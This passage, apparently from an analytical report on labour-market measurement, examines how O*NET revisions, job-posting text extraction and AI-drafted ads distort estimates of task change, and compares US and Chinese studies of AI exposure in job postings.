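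The remedy is to compare each occupation only at the dates of its own surveys and divide the change by the years between them. O*NET's *Database Update Summary* directs researchers to a separate file of longitudinal updates for such work. This method removes the false jump, but it leaves a sample of about a tenth to a fifth of occupations each year, and O*NET doesn't choose them at random. The Department of Labor's plans give priority to fast-growing or newly emerging occupations, whose tasks may change faster than those of other occupations. The mix also varies from year to year. In release 30.0, O*NET added or revised emerging tasks in 30 occupations, equal to 38 percent of those with new task ratings. In release 31.0 the figure was 49 occupations, or 24 percent. The lower percentage is more likely due to a different set of occupations than to slower change in American work in 2026.

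### Rule changes that look like task change

In release 29.0, O*NET raised the share of respondents who must consider a task relevant for it to stay on an occupation's list from 10 percent to 25 percent. The change affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations, not counting the 80 that O*NET had just surveyed. That is about two tasks per occupation. An occupation that loses two of its 19 tasks has a list turnover of 10.5 percent, even though its work has not changed. Share-weighted change would be much smaller, because few workers do these tasks.

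The higher cut-off also makes O*NET slower to pick up new work. Under the old rule, reviewing AI-written code could have been added to programmers' task list once 10 percent of respondents said it was relevant, whereas the new rule requires 25 percent. Small samples can add to the delay. With 30 respondents, a task relevant to 35 percent of workers will fall below the cut-off by chance about one time in eight.

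The largest break came in release 25.1, when O*NET adopted its 2019 list of occupations to match a revised federal classification. It added 62 occupations, changed the codes, titles or descriptions of 345, and added or updated task statements in 127. It filled in ratings for 53 occupations by combining those of one or more predecessors. If two occupations merge, the new one can inherit tasks from both, so each group of workers appears to have taken on the other's duties at once.

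Other revisions affect only some methods. In release 28.3, O*NET reworded task statements in 39 occupations to update the language about people with disabilities. A comparison of exact wording would count these changes as churn. Detailed work activities have standard wording, but analysts revise the links between tasks and these activities on an irregular schedule. They revised links in 238 occupations for release 26.0 and in 12 for release 27.0, so a churn rate based on the links could fall by 95 percent in a year only because analysts revised fewer occupations.

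O*NET reorganised its whole database in release 30.3, in May 2026. It renamed files and columns, split the skills file and the education file into several parts, and moved the software categories. The release notes mention no new task ratings, but a program written for the earlier layout could still report that whole categories of skills had disappeared and others had appeared, unless the researcher used O*NET's conversion tables. A few months earlier, in release 30.2, O*NET had replaced its five levels of job preparation with four and reassigned 325 occupations. According to its *What's New?* page, O*NET will also expand its measures of working conditions from 57 to 81, adding measures such as remote work and electronic monitoring, which will have no earlier values for comparison.

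The mix of people who answer the surveys is also changing, though more slowly. Fewer businesses and workers now respond, and the Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement for O*NET Data Collection Program* (2023) describes using larger samples and more expert surveys to compensate. Its final version estimates that experts could cover 40 percent of occupations by February 2027, up from 25 percent. A trainer may describe how a job should be done, while a worker describes what they did recently. When an occupation switches between worker and expert surveys, some of the change in its ratings will therefore come from the change of respondent.

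### Studies that compare releases

Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, compared O*NET's 2018 and 2022 releases, partly to test whether job advertisements anticipate its revisions. They found that the task lists had changed for 46 percent of the occupations they could match, while the list of occupations had stayed fairly stable. The survey schedule could account for most of these changes. O*NET published 480 updates based on information from workers and experts between the two releases, which would cover 52 percent of its 923 occupations if none was updated more than once.

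The share of occupations whose task lists changed is close to the share that O*NET surveyed. Perhaps the lists changed for nearly nine in ten of the surveyed occupations, or perhaps for fewer, and the rest of the 46 percent came from the new classification introduced between the two releases. Either way, the 46 percent is not a rate of change for 2018 to 2022, because the previous survey of many of these occupations took place years before 2018. The measure also counts a list with one altered task the same as a completely rewritten one. If sampling error gave each of an occupation's 19 tasks a 3 percent chance of wrongly dropping out, 44 percent of occupations would lose at least one task without any change in the work.

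Freeman and colleagues' finding that most change between 2005 and 2015 took place within occupations is more reliable. They used 170 job characteristics that O*NET covers for every occupation, so adding or deleting tasks could not affect the result. The period was also long enough, since O*NET published nearly 1,300 updates between December 2005 and August 2015, or about 1.4 for each of today's occupations. Any out-of-date ratings would have made change within occupations look smaller, which would have weakened the finding. Freeman and colleagues also found only weak links between how automatable an occupation was and how its employment changed. Because these results predate generative AI, they are a useful baseline for normal change.

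The third study, *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026), covers the AI period. It follows O*NET's ratings of the abilities, skills and knowledge that each occupation required from 2011 to 2025. The researchers multiplied the required level of each capability by its importance to the job, and compared changes in this score with two measures of AI progress. The first uses leading models' scores on 383 benchmarks from 2023 to 2025, with the benchmarks matched to human capabilities by comparing written descriptions. The second tracks how much attention news and research gave to each area of AI over the full period. Within occupations, required proficiency rose in the capabilities most exposed to AI, but the occupations most exposed overall came to require a narrower range of capabilities. The researchers conclude that AI is making jobs more specialised.

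They treat O*NET as a yearly record, with a value for every occupation in every year, but most of those values are carried forward from earlier years. O*NET published about 1,400 updates from 2012 to 2025, while a full yearly record of 923 occupations would have needed nearly 13,000. Only about one in nine year-to-year comparisons could therefore contain new information. The problem is worse in one respect for the benchmark measure, because the releases of 2023 to 2025 updated no more than 29 percent of occupations.

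Timing alone would not easily produce the result within occupations, since O*NET usually updates an occupation's abilities and skills together. The narrowing across occupations is more doubtful, because it depends on which occupations were updated. Changes in the questionnaire could affect both results. The rating scales use short examples to show what each level means, and O*NET revised 89 of those examples for abilities and skills in release 26.0. It revised others for knowledge in release 26.1 and changed the knowledge scale again in October 2024. If the new examples led raters to give higher ratings for reasoning or writing than for lifting, the result would look like an effect of AI. Trained analysts rate the abilities and skills. They see workers' answers but don't do the jobs, and they may have their own views about how AI is changing those jobs.

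### The faster parts, and the official AI ratings

O*NET updates its software skills faster than its task statements. It draws these skills largely from job postings, and about every quarter it updates its list of "hot technologies", the software that employers ask for most often. It also marks which software is in demand within each occupation. A new AI tool could appear in this data within months, years before it changed a task statement. But a request for a program in a job posting doesn't show which tasks the worker will use it for, or whether it replaces anything.

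These lists also have breaks in comparability. O*NET had 182 hot technologies before it redefined the term in release 27.1, and 157 afterwards. In release 30.1, in December, it marked more than 2,400 pairings of software and occupation as in demand, across 495 occupations. In release 30.3, the following May, it again marked more than 2,400, but across 285 occupations. It's very unlikely that 210 occupations lost all their in-demand software in five months, so a change in method is the more likely explanation.

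O*NET may also start publishing its own ratings of AI's impact. Putka and colleagues, writing for the programme in June 2026, propose 16 indices covering everything from the skills a job needs to performance in the job as a whole. They want O*NET to avoid relying on outside data that could stop at any time, and AI companies' usage records fit that description. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own ratings in August 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

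Official ratings of AI exposure would be more consistent than researchers' many competing scores, but they can't replace a churn rate. Exposure can rise because a company has released a better model. Programmers' exposure might rise every year for five years while O*NET's list of their tasks stayed the same, either because their work hadn't changed or because nobody had surveyed them.

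## Reading tasks from job postings

Employers advertise millions of jobs every month, and most ads describe some of the work. Ads can therefore show a change in tasks within weeks or months, whereas O*NET, at its recent pace, takes about a decade to survey every occupation. But an ad is free text written to attract applicants, and researchers have to turn it into data before they can calculate a churn rate.

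The Job Ad Analysis Toolkit, a set of free programs, is one well-documented way to read tasks from job postings. In *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) explain how they built it and used it to match the text of more than 155 million US ads from 2015 to 2025 with O*NET's task statements.

### From an ad to a monthly series

The ads come from the National Labor Exchange, a non-profit partnership between an employers' association and the state workforce agencies, which collects them from more than 300,000 employers. Commercial companies such as Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies, scrape job boards and company websites instead, and often pick up the same ad several times. When a University of Virginia team compared samples from the two sources, Burning Glass had 24 percent more ads, but 29 percent of its ads were duplicates,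 compared with 6 percent of the exchange's. Without duplicates, Burning Glass had about 88 ads for every 94 in the exchange. Duplicates distort a task series because they give extra weight to employers who advertise on many sites.

After removing duplicates, researchers assign each ad to an occupation. The toolkit compares the ad's job title with O*NET's lists of titles and picks the occupation with the closest match. Titles are an unreliable guide because the same one can belong to several occupations. O*NET lists "data analyst" under nine, and the toolkit puts all data analysts among the financial quantitative analysts. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested this step on forms in which American employers had given a job title and an occupation code for foreign workers they wanted to hire. The toolkit chose the same detailed occupation as the employer in 47 percent of cases and the same broad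 group in 72 percent. No program could match every employer's code, because employers gave an average of 21 different codes for the same title. Errors at this step can make between-occupation change look like within-occupation change. If firms hire more data analysts, for example, the tasks of financial quantitative analysts will appear to change.

Next, the toolkit reads the ad sentence by sentence. A small language model, trained on about 150,000 examples, discards sentences that don't describe a task. A second model converts each remaining sentence into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and does the same for O*NET's task statements. The closeness of two lists, A and B, is their cosine similarity:

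cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ ÷ (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Two identical lists score 1. The toolkit pairs each sentence with the highest-scoring task statement and keeps the match if the score is above 0.90. An ad for any occupation can match any of the roughly 20,000 statements, so the toolkit can detect one occupation taking on another's tasks. It can't detect tasks that are missing from O*NET.

The final step is to count tasks by month. The exchange files ads by the month they close, but a quarter of them stay online for more than 90 days, and 20 have been up for 16 years. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore count an ad in every month from its first appearance to its closing. This smooths the series but makes it slower to reflect changes, because an ad written in January still counts in April if it remains online. Researchers who want to detect changes early would do better to count only new ads.

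### How accurate the matches are

Meisenbacher and colleagues checked a sample of matches by hand and found that 7 of the 165 scoring above 0.90 were wrong, as were 65 of the 90 scoring lower. They set the cut-off at 0.90, although this discarded 60 percent of the matches. They then ran the toolkit on 213,000 ads from spring 2022 and had three language models judge samples of the results. From these judgements they estimate that 85 percent of the toolkit's task labels are correct (precision) and that the toolkit finds 56 percent of the tasks it should (recall).

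These estimates depend on which language model judges the matches. For matches that scored 0.90, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 73 percent, Llama 3.3 accepted 72 percent and GPT-4o mini only 52 percent. The model that picks out task sentences scored 0.99 out of 1 on examples held back from its training data, but only about 0.8 when the language models judged ordinary sentences. Even two people who checked the toolkit's matches for skills, which a separate part of the program handles, agreed in only 78 percent of cases.

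A recall of 56 percent would make a churn rate based on single ads useless, but it does less harm in a series that pools thousands of them. If 30 percent of programming ads mention testing, the toolkit would find it in about 17 percent. This undercount matters little as long as recall is constant. But if ads became easier to read and recall rose to 65 percent, the measured figure would rise from 17 to almost 20 percent without any change in the work.

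In an ad for a barista, the toolkit correctly finds the tasks of serving drinks, restocking shelves and taking part in training, but it also finds "assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel", although the ad doesn't mention projects. Across all occupations, that task grew from 0.6 percent of matched tasks in 2015 to 6.0 percent in 2025. Among software developers, it went from outside the ten most common tasks to 43.8 percent of mentions of the top ten. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that work may have shifted towards project teams or outside contractors, and call for further investigation. It's hard to believe that developers spend so much time assigning duties, and the error in the barista ad suggests that some of the growth comes from stock phrases that the toolkit misclassifies.

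Ads also leave out obvious tasks. The toolkit's fifteen most common tasks for firefighters and O*NET's fifteen most important share only one statement, about driving and operating fire engines. Some of the others are near equivalents, but only O*NET's list includes putting on protective clothing and climbing ladders, which employers presumably see no need to mention. The toolkit's list wrongly includes interviewing and hiring applicants, an error Meisenbacher and colleagues noticed in many occupations. It arises because ads describe the interview the applicant will face.

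### Keywords, similarity and language models

The toolkit matches texts by similarity. The older method is to count keywords, which is fast and easy to repeat but ignores context. For example, O*NET's list of tools includes "scale" and "range", which usually mean something else in a job ad. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, looked at US ads that mentioned AI between July 2024 and June 2025. It found that 52 percent were about building AI tools or using AI models directly, 14 percent mentioned AI in recruitment, and about a quarter gave no clear context. Counting every mention as a sign of adoption would therefore greatly overstate adoption.

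The newest method is to have a large language model read each ad and list its tasks. This can find tasks missing from existing lists, and it has become affordable. If an average ad contains 600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and a cheap model costs 10 cents per million tokens, reading 155 million ads once would cost about $9,300, plus the cost of the output. Meisenbacher and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2024 in which small specialised models were more accurate than general ones, but this may no longer be true because general models have improved so much since then.

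| Method | Cost | Accuracy | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Very low | Poor for words with several meanings | The rule stays the same, but employers' vocabulary changes |
| Text similarity | 10 to 14 days on one graphics processor for 155 million ads | Precision 85 percent and recall 56 percent in the toolkit | The model stays the same, but changes in writing style affect the scores |
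| Large language model | Thousands of dollars or more for each reading | Takes context into account, but models disagree | Breaks when the model changes, unless researchers reread the old ads |

When measuring a churn rate, a consistent method matters more than accuracy at any one date. If a data company had used GPT-4o mini to approve borderline matches until 2024 and then switched to Gemini 2.0 Flash, the number approved would have jumped by 40 percent. A sensible compromise is to have a large language model label a sample of ads from every year, train a small model on those labels, and run the small model unchanged over the whole archive.

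### What ads showed before ChatGPT

The longest record comes from newspapers. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues extracted 6.6 million job ads from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe* for *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (2017), a working paper that became a journal article in 2020. They found occupation codes for 4.2 million of the ads. They also counted words associated with five types of task, such as "bookkeeping" for routine cognitive work and "analyze" for nonroutine analytic work.

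Between the early 1960s and the late 1990s, words for routine manual tasks fell from 0.76 to 0.08 per thousand words of job ad text, and words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 1.01 to 0.57. Words for analytic tasks rose from 3.36 to 5.83. For four of the five task types, changes within occupations accounted for 83 to 94 percent of the total change. Words for the fifth type, nonroutine manual work such as repairs, rose more than twice as much within occupations as overall, because employment shifted away from the occupations that did most of this work.

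Atalay and colleagues took care to separate changes in work from changes in language. Use of "innovative" grew faster than use of "creative" over the period, so a list with only one of these words would have given a false trend. To avoid this, they used a language-processing model to add words that appear in similar contexts. They also checked that ads had not become much longer and that the share of unreadable words had not changed. A government occupational dictionary showed jobs moving from analytic to routine manual tasks between 1977 and 1991, the opposite of the result from the ads. But its editors had left many entries unchanged between editions, a problem that ads don't have.

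In the newspaper data, employers rarely mentioned a skill or activity unless O*NET rated it at least 3 or 3.5 out of 5 for importance in that occupation. A new task that takes up a small part of the week may therefore be missing from ads for years.

Deming and Noray, whose method Tong and colleagues later revised, measured change in online ads from 2007 to 2019. For each occupation, they took the share of ads that asked for each skill and added up the changes:

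skill change = Σ |share of ads in 2019 − share of ads in 2007|

If 40 percent of programming ads asked for Python in the first year and 60 percent in the second, Python would add 0.2 to the total. The formula resembles share-weighted change, but one ad can ask for many skills, so the shares add up to more than 1 and the result is not a percentage of the job. Technical occupations changed fastest. Graduates in computer science, engineering and business started with a large earnings advantage that shrank quickly, and they tended to leave the fastest-changing occupations as they gained experience. This is some evidence, from before generative AI, that changes in ads are related to pay.

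### Lightcast's figures

Lightcast calculates its widely quoted figures with a similar formula. According to Lightcast's *The Speed of Skill Change* (2025), 32 percent of the average American job's skills changed between 2021 and 2024, and the figure was 75 percent in the quarter of occupations that changed most. The company sells job-market data and advice on workforce planning, so it has an interest in reporting rapid change.

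The 32 percent is an average score on an index from 0 to 100, not a share of skills in the ordinary sense. To calculate the index, Lightcast adds up the changes in the share of ads that list each skill, gives extra weight to skills that are well paid or found in many occupations, and rescales the totals. Lightcast's *The UK Skills Revolution* (2025) gives a nearly identical 33 percent for Britain since 2021, but that figure covers only the top 20 skills for the average job, so the two don't corroborate each other.

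Lightcast also concludes that change is accelerating, because an earlier edition of the index gave 37 percent for 2016 to 2021, or 7.4 points a year, compared with 10.7 points a year for 2021 to 2024. But random error doesn't grow with the length of the comparison. If error contributed 24.5 points to both figures and real change was a steady 2.5 points a year, the totals would be 37 and 32 with no acceleration. The true error may be much smaller, but Lightcast's figures aren't enough to rule this out.

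Some of the details also look wrong. For example, the share of case worker ads asking for a "green" skill supposedly rose from under 0.5 percent to 53 percent in three years, but few case workers can have taken up environmental work in that time. Lightcast may have changed how its software labels phrases, or employers may have added sustainability statements to all their ads.

### Biases and remedies

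An ad describes a job that an employer wants to fill, which may differ from the work of existing staff. Suppose that a tenth of programmers are new hires, and that only they review AI-written code, which takes a fifth of their time. Even with perfectly accurate ads, a researcher would estimate that the task takes up 20 percent of programmers' work, when the true figure is 2 percent. Conversely, ads understate the task when a firm gives it to existing programmers, because the firm then has no reason to advertise. Atalay and colleagues weighted occupations by employment in the census, which stops occupations with high turnover from dominating the results, but only a survey of workers can show what existing staff do.

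Employers also ask for more when workers are plentiful. Hershbein and Kahn, and separately Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, found that skill requirements in online ads rose after the Great Recession of 2008 and 2009. Modestino and her colleagues emphasise the supply of workers, while Hershbein and Kahn argue that the recession pushed firms to adopt new technology. Researchers can test these explanations by comparing regions with different unemployment rates and checking whether requirements fall again when workers become scarce. Weak hiring in occupations exposed to AI would create the same ambiguity today. Demands for degrees and experience are the most likely to reflect weak hiring, so a churn rate should leave them out.

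The mix of ads changes too. In 2024, the exchange had too many ads for managers and computer workers and too few from manufacturing, construction, hotels and restaurants, and the excess of ads for managers had grown over time. Fixed employment weights correct for shifts between occupations. Researchers can correct for shifts between employers by following only those that advertise throughout the period, but this excludes new companies, which may be among the first to reorganise work around AI.

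Employers reuse much of the text in their ads for years, which hides real changes in the jobs. When a large employer rewrites its template, thousands of jobs seem to change on the same day. To address this, researchers can delete passages that appear in all of an employer's ads or count each distinct text once. New laws can also change what ads contain. Between 10 and 13 percent of ads mentioned pay before 2022, and the share rose to 39.6 percent in May 2025 as several states began to require it.

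Finally, many ads list skills and say little about tasks. "Python" and "attention to detail" describe the applicant. A new demand for Python could mean a new task or just a new way of doing an old one. The toolkit uses a separate program to match skills to a European classification. Separating skills from tasks reduces confusion but leaves little to analyse in ads that describe only the ideal candidate.

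### Ads written by AI

Employers now use AI to draft job ads, which can change the wording even when the work is the same. In *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) studied an experiment on an online freelance marketplace in June and July 2023. The marketplace randomly offered some first-time employers an AI-written first draft, and 75 percent of them accepted. The 181,962 employers in the sample posted 50,125 jobs.

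The offer of an AI draft raised the length of the median post from 56 words to 88. Software posts listed 7 percent more skills than those in the control group, while administrative posts listed 9 percent fewer. The posts also became more alike. One employer asked in a single sentence for a spreadsheet of search-term frequencies, and the AI's draft added attention to detail and time management to the requirements.

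Wording may not explain all of the difference, because employers offered AI drafting were also 20 percent more likely to post a job, and the extra jobs may have been of a different kind. The extra posts did not increase overall hiring, so AI drafting can also inflate the number of ads. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), the later version of the study, concludes that the AI-assisted posts were more generic and less informative.

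Meisenbacher and colleagues found signs that employers in the wider job market were also using AI to draft ads. The readability of American job ads rose sharply after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It rose fastest in the information sector, more slowly in education and health care, and only a little in public administration. AI was probably also changing work fastest in the information sector, so comparing more and less exposed occupations won't separate changes in wording from changes in work. AI drafting could first raise measured churn, as employers switch to the new style, and later lower it, as ads for different jobs use the same phrases.

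This makes some recent findings hard to interpret. Westby's research on entry-level jobs found that junior vacancies had shifted towards problem solving, communication and attention to detail. Employers may want these qualities more now that AI does some of the junior work, but AI also adds phrases like these to job ads unprompted.

Researchers could directly measure how much false churn AI-written ads create by having an AI model rewrite ads from 2021 and running both versions through the same extraction program. The jobs are identical, so any difference in measured tasks comes from the rewriting. They should repeat this with several models, because each has its own style. They should also use short requests like those employers type, because a model adds more of its own content when the request has less detail.

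A second test would estimate which real ads AI had written. Wiles and Horton also generated AI drafts for employers in the control group, who never saw them, and compared each draft with the employer's own post. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.3 in the control group and 0.89 among employers who had accepted the offer. Researchers could generate a draft for every ad in an archive, using ads from before ChatGPT as the baseline. They could then check whether tasks had also changed in ads that look human-written. Employers who write their ads with AI probably use it more in other work, so the comparison should follow the same employer over time. The drafting tool is probably the cause if the tasks in an employer's ads change abruptly in the same month as its writing style, and if ads for dishwashers change as much as ads for programmers.

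## What job postings show since ChatGPT

Employers can respond to AI by advertising different jobs or by changing the tasks in the jobs they advertise. Two large studies from 2026 tried to separate these responses. Both found that advertised work had become slightly less exposed to AI, mainly because exposed occupations made up a smaller share of ads. Wang and colleagues also found that exposed tasks had become less common within the jobs that employers in the United States kept advertising, while Chen and colleagues found no sign of this in China. A churn rate that measured only changes within occupations would have captured part of the American shift and missed the Chinese one.

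### American postings from 2021 to mid-2025

Wang and colleagues started with the 188 million postings that Lightcast collected between January 2021 and June 2025. They divided these into 25,349 cells, each covering one occupation in one industry at one level of seniority, and sampled 5 percent of the ads in every cell for every half-year. This gave them 9.4 million postings. A small language model listed between three and ten tasks in each posting, and a second model judged whether existing AI tools could at least halve the time each task takes. A posting's score is

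exposure = share of tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up + ½ × share that would need extra software

Tasks that call for specialised skills count double in these shares. In one ad for a technical consultant, tasks in the first group, such as building web applications, made up 11/15 of the weighted total and tasks in the second made up 4/15, so the ad scored 0.87. The second model applied the same standard to ads of every date, so improvements in AI could not raise the scores.

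The average score over the whole period was 0.396. Wang and colleagues describe a fall in 2023 followed by a partial recovery, but the quarterly figures in their appendix show that the recovery did not last. The table gives the change from the 2021 average:

| Half-year | First quarter of the half | Second quarter of the half |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, first half | +0.017 | +0.013 |
| 2022, second half | +0.007 | +0.003 |
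| 2023, first half | +0.003 | −0.002 |
| 2023, second half | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| 2024, first half | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| 2024, second half | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| 2025, first half | −0.010 | −0.020 |

The fall is small and oddly abrupt. Exposure averaged about 0.40 in 2021, and the lowest figure, for the second quarter of 2025, is only 5 percent below that. Most of the first drop came in a single quarter, and half of it had disappeared by early 2024. Random sampling error can't explain such jumps, because each quarter has about half a million postings. But each jump falls on a boundary between two half-yearly samples, and employers don't usually rewrite their jobs all at once. A change in how Lightcast labelled ads, or in how the researchers processed one batch, could produce the same pattern. Researchers would need to rule this out before using the series to date the arrival of AI.

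The decomposition covers eight quarters, starting with the third quarter of 2023. The changing mix of jobs accounts for 52 percent of the movement in exposure, changes within jobs for 39.5 percent, and the interaction between the two for 8.5 percent. Wang and colleagues added up the quarterly changes without regard to sign, so these are shares of total movement in both directions and only roughly shares of the fall.

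If changes within jobs caused about 40 percent of the decline to mid-2025, they lowered average exposure by 0.008. When a posting with ten equally weighted tasks swaps one directly exposed task for an unexposed one, its exposure falls by 0.1. Average exposure would therefore fall by 0.008 if one posting in twelve made that swap over about four years.

The proportions differ by seniority:

| Postings | Number | Mix of jobs | Within jobs | Interaction |
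|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.66 million | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 8.14 million | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 0.58 million | 71% | 24% | 5% |

Lightcast labels a posting junior or senior only if the wording is clear and puts the rest in the middle group, which therefore dominates the overall result. Senior postings are the most exposed, averaging 0.582, compared with 0.426 for junior ones. They began to shift away from exposed jobs in the second quarter of 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have started that shift. The interaction between changes in hiring and changes in exposure is unusually large for junior postings, because junior hiring grew in some jobs whose exposure was falling and shrank in others whose exposure was rising.

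In a separate regression comparing postings before and after ChatGPT's release, average exposure fell from 0.404 to 0.389. Changes in the jobs' recorded characteristics explain about two-thirds of the drop, and occupation accounts for about 90 percent of that explained part. Some of the remaining explained part comes from the decline of remote work, from 6.1 to 5.1 percent of postings, because remote jobs are much more exposed than others. Many employers were calling staff back to the office in those years for reasons unrelated to AI.

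### Chinese postings from late 2023 to early 2026

Chen and colleagues gathered 752.6 million ads posted on China's five leading recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. They used language models to build a vocabulary of 44,479 tasks from a sample of the ads. Five models then wrote search patterns for each task, and the researchers ran the set that worked best over all the ads with an ordinary text-matching program. Another model gave each task an exposure score between 0 and 1, which stays the same in every ad. Greeting walk-in customers scored 0.20, and analysing data scored 0.75.

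The main comparison runs from the last quarter of 2023 to the first four months of 2026, on the two largest platforms. Chen and colleagues fitted a line to the 962 occupations that had at least 1,000 ads in both periods:

change in log share of ads = constant + slope × exposure

The slope was −1.33. If one occupation scored 0.1 higher on exposure than another, its share of ads typically ended up about 12 percent lower relative to where it began. A similar line was fitted to 697 broad categories of task, using each category's share of all the tasks and requirements that ads mentioned. Its slope was −0.83, which means a share about 8 percent lower for the same difference in exposure. Both correlations are weak, at about −0.25, so many exposed occupations gained share.

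Tasks declined less than occupations because a task can belong to several occupations. If employers advertise for fewer market researchers, fewer ads mention data analysis, but it still appears in ads for logistics planners and hospital managers. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact gap between the slopes, because they weighted occupations by their number of ads but weighted all task categories equally. The gap is wider when tasks and occupations are weighted the same way.

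The decomposition is better evidence. On the largest platform, the total slope was −0.76. Changes in the mix of occupations accounted for −0.74 of that, and changes in the mix of tasks within occupations accounted for −0.01. So within surviving occupations, employers were no more likely to drop exposed tasks than unexposed ones.

This does not mean that the occupations stood still, because swaps between equally exposed tasks leave the slope at zero.

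Chen and colleagues also tracked average exposure each month on the three platforms with the most stable coverage. It fell by 0.012, but would have risen by 0.012 if the mix of occupations had not changed. The average covers candidate requirements as well as tasks, so it isn't a pure measure of work. Even so, exposure within occupations rose, the opposite of the American result.

### Why the results conflict

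The two studies cover different periods, which explains some of their disagreement. The sharpest fall in the American series came in the third quarter of 2023, just before the Chinese comparison begins. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2025, which both studies cover, American exposure fell only slightly, from 0.018 to 0.020 below its 2021 level. But Wang and colleagues report that the part due to change within jobs kept growing after the third quarter of 2023, so a later starting date would probably narrow the disagreement but not end it. They could check by rerunning the decomposition with the last quarter of 2023 as the base.

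The width of the job cells makes the conflict harder to explain. Wang and colleagues used narrower cells in their main analysis than Chen and colleagues did, which should have left less change within jobs, but they found more. When Chen and colleagues repeated their monthly analysis with 22,338 combinations of occupation and industry, the result hardly changed. Their broad task categories don't explain the conflict either, since the monthly averages use the scores of individual tasks and still show no fall within occupations.

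Differences in how the studies score tasks are a more likely cause. In the American study, a model writes new task descriptions for each ad, so the same work can receive different scores when employers word it differently. The task weights also depend on Lightcast's skill labels. For example, an ad with one directly exposed task linked to a specialised skill and one unexposed task linked to a common skill scores 2/3. If Lightcast relabelled the specialised skill as common, the same ad would score 1/2. The model is also limited to ten tasks per ad, so it has to leave more out as ads get longer.

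A fixed vocabulary avoids these errors but can miss tasks that employers describe in unfamiliar words. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing their search patterns with a language model's reading of held-out ads. The correlation stayed between 0.71 and 0.73 in every year from 2022 to 2026. The search patterns are only moderately accurate, but their accuracy is steady, which matters more for measuring a trend.

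AI-written ads could widen the gap. If a model classifies the stock phrases in AI drafts as unexposed tasks, measured exposure will fall in every kind of job, even if nobody's work has changed. The timing fits imperfectly, because the style of American ads changed soon after ChatGPT's release, but change within jobs stayed close to zero until the third quarter of 2023. If Chinese employers used AI in the same way, the stock phrases should also have lowered the Chinese averages within occupations, but those averages rose.

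The business cycle could well explain the part on which the studies agree, the shift in the mix of jobs. A rise in interest rates or a property slump makes some occupations shrink faster than others, but less obviously affects the tasks within each. Wang and colleagues repeated their decomposition within each broad sector, so that shifts between sectors could not affect it. The part due to the mix of jobs shrank, while the part due to change within jobs stayed about the same. In China, exposure still fell when Chen and colleagues left out real estate, construction, and information and software. Neither check rules out a slump that hits particular occupations across many sectors.

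The results may also differ because the countries do. Sales and service work makes up half of the Chinese ads, and Chinese firms may find it easier to stop hiring for a job than to redesign it. No existing study can separate such differences from differences in method.

Researchers could test whether the difference between the countries is real by running both methods on both sets of ads, with the same dates, job cells and formula. If both methods found change within jobs in the United States but not in China, the difference would be real. If only the American method found change, and found it in both countries, the difference would come from the scoring. The experiment would not be very expensive. Chen and colleagues spent less than 9,000 yuan on merging phrases into tasks and scoring the full vocabulary, and the American method needs only a sample.

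A simpler test would use the American data alone. Wang and colleagues could group the task descriptions from their first model, give each group a single score, and drop the weights based on skill labels. If the change within jobs then disappeared, it would have come from wording or labelling. None of these tests would show whether employers had changed the work or only how they write about it, because both methods use the same text.

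### Fewer ads for exposed occupations

Several other studies from 2026 counted ads without analysing their tasks. Dodini and Smith used Lightcast's ads for Texas in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published in September. Their exposure scores came from Anthropic, which compares O*NET's tasks with what people use its chatbot Claude to do. They compared more and less exposed occupations within the same industry. For each additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate, postings fell by 5 percent by the end of 2023 and by about 8 percent by early 2025. National results were similar.

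The decline came partly from existing firms, not only from new firms that need fewer people. Dodini and Smith followed firms that advertised throughout the period and found that the more exposed firms cut their postings by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026 and shifted their remaining ads towards less exposed occupations. In total, the estimates imply that AI reduced Texas postings by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025. The analysis gives each occupation one fixed exposure score, so it can detect changes only in the mix of occupations. If a firm rewrote every job it advertised but kept the same titles, the results would be the same.

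The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) used the same two sources and came to a different conclusion. It compared occupations that scored at least 0.2 with all others, using national data from 2018 onwards. Postings for the exposed group were already falling behind before ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior jobs moved roughly in parallel.

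Differences in study design may explain this. Dodini and Smith compare jobs within an industry, so a slump across the technology industry would not affect their estimate, while the New York economists compare jobs across the entire economy. But comparing jobs within industries can't remove the effect of a shock to particular occupations. If banks, hospitals and software firms all hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then cut back, programmers would fall behind other occupations in every industry, which would look like an effect of AI.

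The total number of job postings shows even less sign of an effect from AI. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) compared AI use with the number of new ads from September 2023 to November 2025. It measured AI use in 72 industries through a Census Bureau survey, and in about a million individual firms through earlier ads that asked for AI skills. Neither measure predicted fewer postings. Taken at face value, the firm-level results mean that AI raised postings in 2025 by between 0.04 and 0.13 percent, which Liu and Webber regard as effectively zero. Demand could still have shifted between occupations, because a firm that replaces an ad for a copywriter with one for an electrician posts the same number of ads.

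### The case against AI as the cause

The main problem with attributing the decline in postings to AI is timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out in *Looking for the Ladder* that exposed occupations are concentrated in industries that are sensitive to interest rates, and that their postings began to fall when the Federal Reserve started raising rates in 2022. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, but the New York Fed found the same timing.

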